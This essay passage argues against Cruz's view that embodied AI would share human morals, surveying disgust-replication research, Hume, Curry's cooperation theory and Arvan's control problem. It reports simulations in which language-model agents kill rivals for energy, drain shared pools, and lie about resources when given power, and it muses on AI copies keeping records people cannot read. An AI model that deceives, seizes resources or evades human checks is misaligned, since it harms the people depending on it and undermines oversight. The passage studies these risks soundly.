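Cruz can answer that his prediction never covered special-purpose devices. That is consistent, but Bostrom's worry would still apply to everything short of fully general intelligence. A better answer would be that alien goals make a machine less capable. To achieve much in a world full of people, a machine has to predict, persuade and work with them, and perhaps only something that shares our concerns can do this well. If so, the most alien machines would also be the least dangerous. Cruz doesn't establish this empirical claim, and confidence tricksters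 count against it, because they understand their victims' concerns very well without sharing them.

### Disgust, dirt and smiles

Cruz's more modest claim, about bodily reactions in moral judgement, draws on research that seemed to show that disgust makes people judge more harshly. In a 2011 experiment, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water, and asked them how wrong various acts were. Those who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly, by 1.09 standard deviations compared with the water group and 1.22 compared with the sweet-drink group. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations a large effect.

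In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. One of the stories, about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog, is close to Cruz's own example. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, but their average ratings of wrongness differed little between drinks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the sweet drink, fruit punch.

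In 2015, Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* They found an average effect of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, reported a figure more favourable to Cruz, 0.40 across 101 studies. However, they used only peer-reviewed publications, and their list includes the 2011 drink experiment but not its replication. Their figure also combines 40 studies of how easily people feel disgust in general, where the average effect was 0.54, with 61 studies of disgust felt at the time, where it was 0.30. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, likewise found that people prone to disgust judge more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23 in data from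 72,443 people. But that doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness, because a strict upbringing might produce both.

The size of the effect also varied with the method. Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of 0.41 when researchers used tastes, smells and other sensory stimuli, 0.05 when they used disgusting surroundings, and 0.00 when they used washing and reminders of cleanliness. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, a direct replication of two well-known experiments from 2008, also found no evidence that cleanliness makes people more lenient.

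Salvo and colleagues also found a clear effect in Western samples (0.43) but almost none in samples from China, Singapore and Taiwan (0.06). This complicates Cruz's suggestion that an AI without bodily reactions would seem "off" to us, because it might seem off to people in the West but normal to people in Singapore.

Most of these experiments tested whether irrelevant disgust, from a drink or a dirty room, affects moral judgement. Salvo and colleagues found that moral violations themselves also tend to provoke disgust (0.55 across 78 studies). Cruz could say that an AI needs this reaction. But people may be disgusted by an act because they already think it wrong, in which case a machine could reach the same verdict without the disgust.

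Bodies do seem to influence feelings, although the pen-in-the-teeth experiment that Cruz mentions failed to replicate when 17 laboratories tested 1,894 people, according to Live Science's *Turns Out, Faking a Smile Might Not Make You Happier After All*. The Many Smiles Collaboration later tested 3,878 people in 19 countries for *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*. People who copied a smile or deliberately moved their faces into one felt happier, while the results with the pen were less conclusive. This finding is about happiness, and extending it to moral judgement takes a further step.

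### Giving language models moral questions

A language model has no body, but it can answer the same moral questions as people. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge needs bodily reactions such as nausea to reach verdicts that make sense to us. The model may have learned from people who had such reactions, but it didn't need to have them itself.

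Matching answers show that a model can predict what people would call wrong, but they don't show that it cares. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would have good reason to learn what people disapprove of, and it could answer a questionnaire as people would while still aiming only to make more paperclips.

A model's answers can also depend on how the question is asked. Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, also in 2023, gave language models the moral foundations questionnaire and found that they could push a model towards particular foundations by choosing the prompt. Studies of concepts also found that the form of the question matters. The models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested came much closer to people when asked for ratings than when they answered freely. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format, it improved only slightly at giving ratings.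 A model that has learned to answer a moral questionnaire well may therefore have learned little that carries over to other tasks.

A better test of a model's values is what it does during a long task when nobody has mentioned morality and cheating would help. The family's robot would have to pass the same test, because having a body would not make what it says about its values any more sincere. It could tell the grandmother that honesty matters to it and then lie about its battery.

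## Do shared conditions of life produce shared morals?

Suppose that every truly intelligent machine has a body in our world and so must cope with finite resources, a need for others and a culture it did not make. Cruz still has to show that living this way would give it morals like ours. When power runs short, the family's robot might come to think that the father has a claim to some of it, or it might see him only as another user of electricity.

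### Seven rules in sixty societies

The best support for Cruz's argument comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Oliver Scott Curry developed it from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. He identifies several problems that recur wherever people live together, and seven kinds of behaviour that solve them: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. The theory implies that no society will think any of these behaviours bad. It suits Cruz's argument better than moral foundations theory does because it starts from the problems agents face.

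The researchers used an archive of ethnographies to study 60 societies from six regions. They read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases in which people seemed to regard one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of them, people seemed to regard it as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property.

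The result is impressive, but a little weaker than 961 out of 962 suggests. The coders counted a bare mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which made approval easier to find than disapproval. On average, they found evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours in each society. Dividing disputed resources, the behaviour closest to Cruz's point about scarcity, had evidence in the fewest societies. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also objects that the theory neglects disgust, which moral foundations theory covers under purity.

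A bigger difficulty for Cruz is that all 60 societies are human. Their members face similar problems, but they also have similar brains, childhoods and ancestors. Curry and colleagues themselves think that natural selection gave people motives to cooperate and that culture then added to them. A machine would face the problems without inheriting those motives. Testing whether the problems alone produce shared morals would require studying creatures that face them but lack our evolutionary history, and the ethnographic record includes none.

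Some of the seven rules would not be very reassuring in a machine anyway. They include taking revenge, favouring one's own group and going to war for it. Even fairness may depend on who is stronger. Curry and colleagues explain that one way to settle a dispute over resources is to divide them in proportion to each side's bargaining power, so the shares are equal only when the two sides are equally powerful.

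### Hume on scarcity and power

In the eighteenth century, Hume imagined in *Of Justice* a world where nature gives everybody more than they could want. Nobody there would bother with property, since anyone who lost something could take another just as good. Cruz's argument about unlimited resources is very similar. Hume also considered extreme scarcity, such as after a shipwreck or in a starving city under siege, where he thought people could seize whatever might save them without committing a crime. Justice is useful when there is too little for everyone to have all they want, but enough for rules about sharing to do some good.

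Whether scarcity produces morals also depends on a creature's motives. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume traced justice to scarcity combined with people's selfishness and limited generosity. He thought self-interest leads people to leave one another's possessions alone once they notice that each will keep more if everyone does so, whereas kindness to strangers is too weak to have this effect. He compared them to two men who row a boat together without having promised to.

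Mutually beneficial cooperation is probably the most promising mechanism for Cruz, because it requires only that an agent understand its own long-term interests. Even a paperclip maximiser could help someone row a boat, but it would stop cooperating when it no longer needed that person's help.

Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

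If we were the weak creatures, a very powerful machine would still have a finite supply of steel and electricity, but it could take our share without fearing what we might do. On Hume's account, only its compassion would protect us, and a shortage of steel would not make it compassionate. Compassion is not always enough even among people. Hume wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over American Indians tempted the Europeans to abandon humanity as well as justice. Those Europeans had bodies, needs and a culture, and they shared a human nature with their victims.

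Hume allowed that weaker people can have other kinds of influence. He wrote that men in many nations denied women property, but that women often won a share of men's rights through charm and skilful persuasion. People might likewise make themselves agreeable to powerful machines, as dogs have to us, but few would choose to rely on doing so.

The philosopher John Rawls later used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which justice has a purpose. They include a rough similarity of powers, so that nobody can dominate everybody else. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) asks whether people and machines could meet that condition. He worries most about machines with a moral psychology like ours, which is roughly what Cruz expects, because he thinks they would probably also have our selfishness and weakness of will. Both are common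 in human societies, but those societies have laws, and no person is so capable that others can't eventually overthrow him. A machine with human temptations and far greater abilities might not face that check.

People could try to protect themselves with off switches and built-in restrictions. But Arvan thinks machines so like us would plausibly be persons, and that these controls would give people nearly unlimited power over them, which people would probably abuse. He considers several ways to restore the balance of power. Capping the machines' abilities may wrong them, improving our own could start an arms race, and watching everything they do raises the usual objections to mass surveillance. Arvan doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble, but it could remain even if Cruz's prediction is entirely correct.

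### Copies with their own tools

Cruz's point that nobody can flourish alone is weaker for software, which is easy to copy. A robot that needs help with a sofa might install a copy of itself in a second robot instead of asking the daughter. It would technically meet Cruz's second condition, because it would still have to coordinate with another agent, but it would not need a human.

Much the same is true of his third condition. A large group of copies could design their own tools, keep records that no person could read, and develop their own customs. The copies might then need to agree with one another but not with us. Hume imagined several families forming a completely isolated society, and concluded that their rules of justice would apply throughout that society but have no force outside it.

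Copies would not automatically get along, either. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same language model played households that shared a reserve of electricity. The researchers told each copy to protect its own supply and gave them no way to communicate. The copies looked after the reserve when it could replenish itself fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20 per cent above the fastest rate of replenishment, they ran the reserve down by asking for too much, which left them with less electricity later. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users could have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to the future.

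So a population of AI copies might well need rules about sharing, as Cruz would expect, but those rules would not have to cover people. His argument is strongest while AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, as they do now.

### What simulated agents do

Nobody has yet raised a generally intelligent robot in a human community to see what morals it acquires. Simulations are the closest substitute, and Cruz can't dismiss them merely because the bodies are virtual, since he accepts virtual bodies for agents that think as if embodied. A simulated agent can run out of energy and have a neighbour who is running out too, but giving it a culture is much harder. Language models, by contrast, have already learned about human morality from text. Neither kind of agent can show what the three conditions alone would do to a general intelligence.

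In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated simple agents that learn by trial and error. They based their first simulation on monkeys that pass food to a neighbour through a mesh. One agent controls the food and its partner has none. At each step, the first agent either eats, which keeps its own energy high, or passes the food, which restores its partner's energy. If it doesn't eat, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping from high energy to low. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

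The first agent learns to reduce its drive, a number that measures how far it is from the state it needs to be in. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose that the agent has high energy and its partner is hungry. If it passes the food, its own expected drive becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35, which is worse by about 0.29. An agent concerned only with its own drive should therefore eat. Yoshida and Man gave some agents a different drive, which included half of the partner's:

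D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

The partner's drive falls by about 2.94 when it gets the food, and half of that is 1.47. Subtracting the 0.29 leaves the agent better off by about 1.18 if it shares. In this single step, sharing is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1, because the agent accepts a 10 per cent chance of a loss to give its partner a certain gain of the same size.

Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times. Only agents with the combined drive kept both partners alive, and seeing the partner's energy was not enough without it. Agents that had the drive and could also see the partner's energy were better at sharing when the partner was hungry.

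Cruz could object that the partner in this simulation had nothing to offer in return. But in another version, both agents moved around a field collecting food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. They still learned to help only when they had the combined drive, even though either might need help later. These were very small networks without language or reputations, and more intelligent agents might have agreed to help each other.

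The researchers also found that agents could learn to infer a partner's energy from its expressions by first learning how their own expressions reflected their energy. But both agents expressed their states in exactly the same way, and a robot with a very different body could not learn what a hungry person looks like by studying itself.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language models a harsher choice. Two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each, in a world without food. Staying still used one unit per step and moving used two. The researchers told the agents that they would die without energy, and that they could share their energy or kill the other agent to take its energy, but did not tell them to survive. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50 per cent. Neither Claude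 model attacked, and one, Claude-3.5-Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but their figures fit six for each model and version. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and six trials are too few to say much about its character. The situation also resembles the shipwreck in which Hume thought the ordinary rules no longer applied, so it does not show how GPT-4o would behave in a milder shortage. The variation between models is a bigger problem for Cruz, because in identical conditions some killed their neighbour and another usually fed it. The difference therefore came from the models and how their developers had made them.

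Borah (2026) tested the effect of unequal power more directly in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In groups of equals, each could take up to $30 per round. Whatever they left doubled, up to $120, so a full pool would refill each round if they took no more than $60 between them. Some groups had a boss, who chose last after seeing what the others had taken. Others had a king, who chose last and could take everything left. In another version, the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

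Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version, and measured how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Compared with groups of equals, this survival rate fell on average by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie. The models faced the same limited resource in every version, but in these three one agent had more power over it.

GPT-4o was the main exception. Its pool survived every run with a boss or an ordinary king, and 60 per cent of runs with a king who could lie. Gemini-3.1-Flash's pool also survived every run with an ordinary king. But in a successful run that Borah charts, GPT-4o's king behaved as a patient but selfish agent would, taking very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when there were no later rounds to save the pool for.

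Bad arithmetic does not fully explain the failures, since GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, yet its pool collapsed almost immediately under a king. Borah's agents could not talk things over, punish greed or form alliances, as people who share a fishery or a forest often do. Cruz could fairly say that the simulation leaves out most of the culture he has in mind. But a sufficiently powerful king might be able to ignore that culture too.

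### Building concern for others into machines

Yoshida and Man's agents became helpful because the researchers included the partner's needs in the agents' goals. Some people think designers of more advanced machines will have to do something similar. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with needs, vulnerable bodies, and something like feelings to guide them. Such a robot would have a stake in its own welfare, but not yet in anyone else's.

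In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued for adding empathy. They distinguished recognising another's feelings from being affected by them, and feared that a machine that could only recognise feelings would behave like a sociopath. Yoshida and Man's results support that distinction, at least for very simple agents.

A robot that felt empathy for the grandmother might still act wrongly, for example by lying to her to keep her calm or neglecting a stranger in greater need. The philosophers Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor want AI to have something closer to virtue, including the ability to notice new moral problems, work out solutions with others and criticise its own values. Arvan quotes their view that AI acting freely in the world is unlikely to be reliably safe without "some machine analog to embodied human virtue".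 Wallach and Vallor share Cruz's interest in embodiment but treat virtue as something designers must work to achieve.

Arvan objects that their list covers nearly everything people do when they think about morality, and that nobody knows how to ensure a machine does it well. He is more hopeful about letting machines learn as children do, through imitation and feedback, which would also fit Cruz's picture of an AI learning a culture. But the philosopher Peter Railton, whose account of childhood Arvan draws on, thinks infants start out inclined to trust and cooperate. If he is right, a machine may need similar inclinations before it can learn much from living among people.

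### Cruz's best reply

Cruz can answer that he claimed embodied AI would share our moral foundations, not that it would behave well. People also kill one another for food and plunder what they hold in common, so a king who empties the pool is misbehaving as humans do. This reply does less to explain Yoshida and Man's selfish agents, which gave no weight to their partner's needs, but he could say that such simple agents have no morality, good or bad.

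The reply also makes Cruz's prediction harder to test. If an AI could share our moral foundations whether it killed its neighbour or fed its neighbour, very little that it did could prove him wrong. To make the prediction testable, he would have to say more about what the foundations require. He could say, for example, that an AI must recognise a complaint about unfairness as a reason to change what it is doing, even if it sometimes decides not to.

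That would still be worth having, because people could argue with such an AI, appeal to its principles and perhaps make it ashamed of itself. They could only make deals with a paperclip maximiser, and only while they had something it wanted.

But Cruz expects AIs to vary in their values as much as people do, and that range includes the values of people who owned slaves. We can live with that range in humans partly because others can usually resist the worst people. A family could unplug a selfish robot, but if an equally selfish machine controlled the power station, they might have to persuade it to keep supplying electricity.
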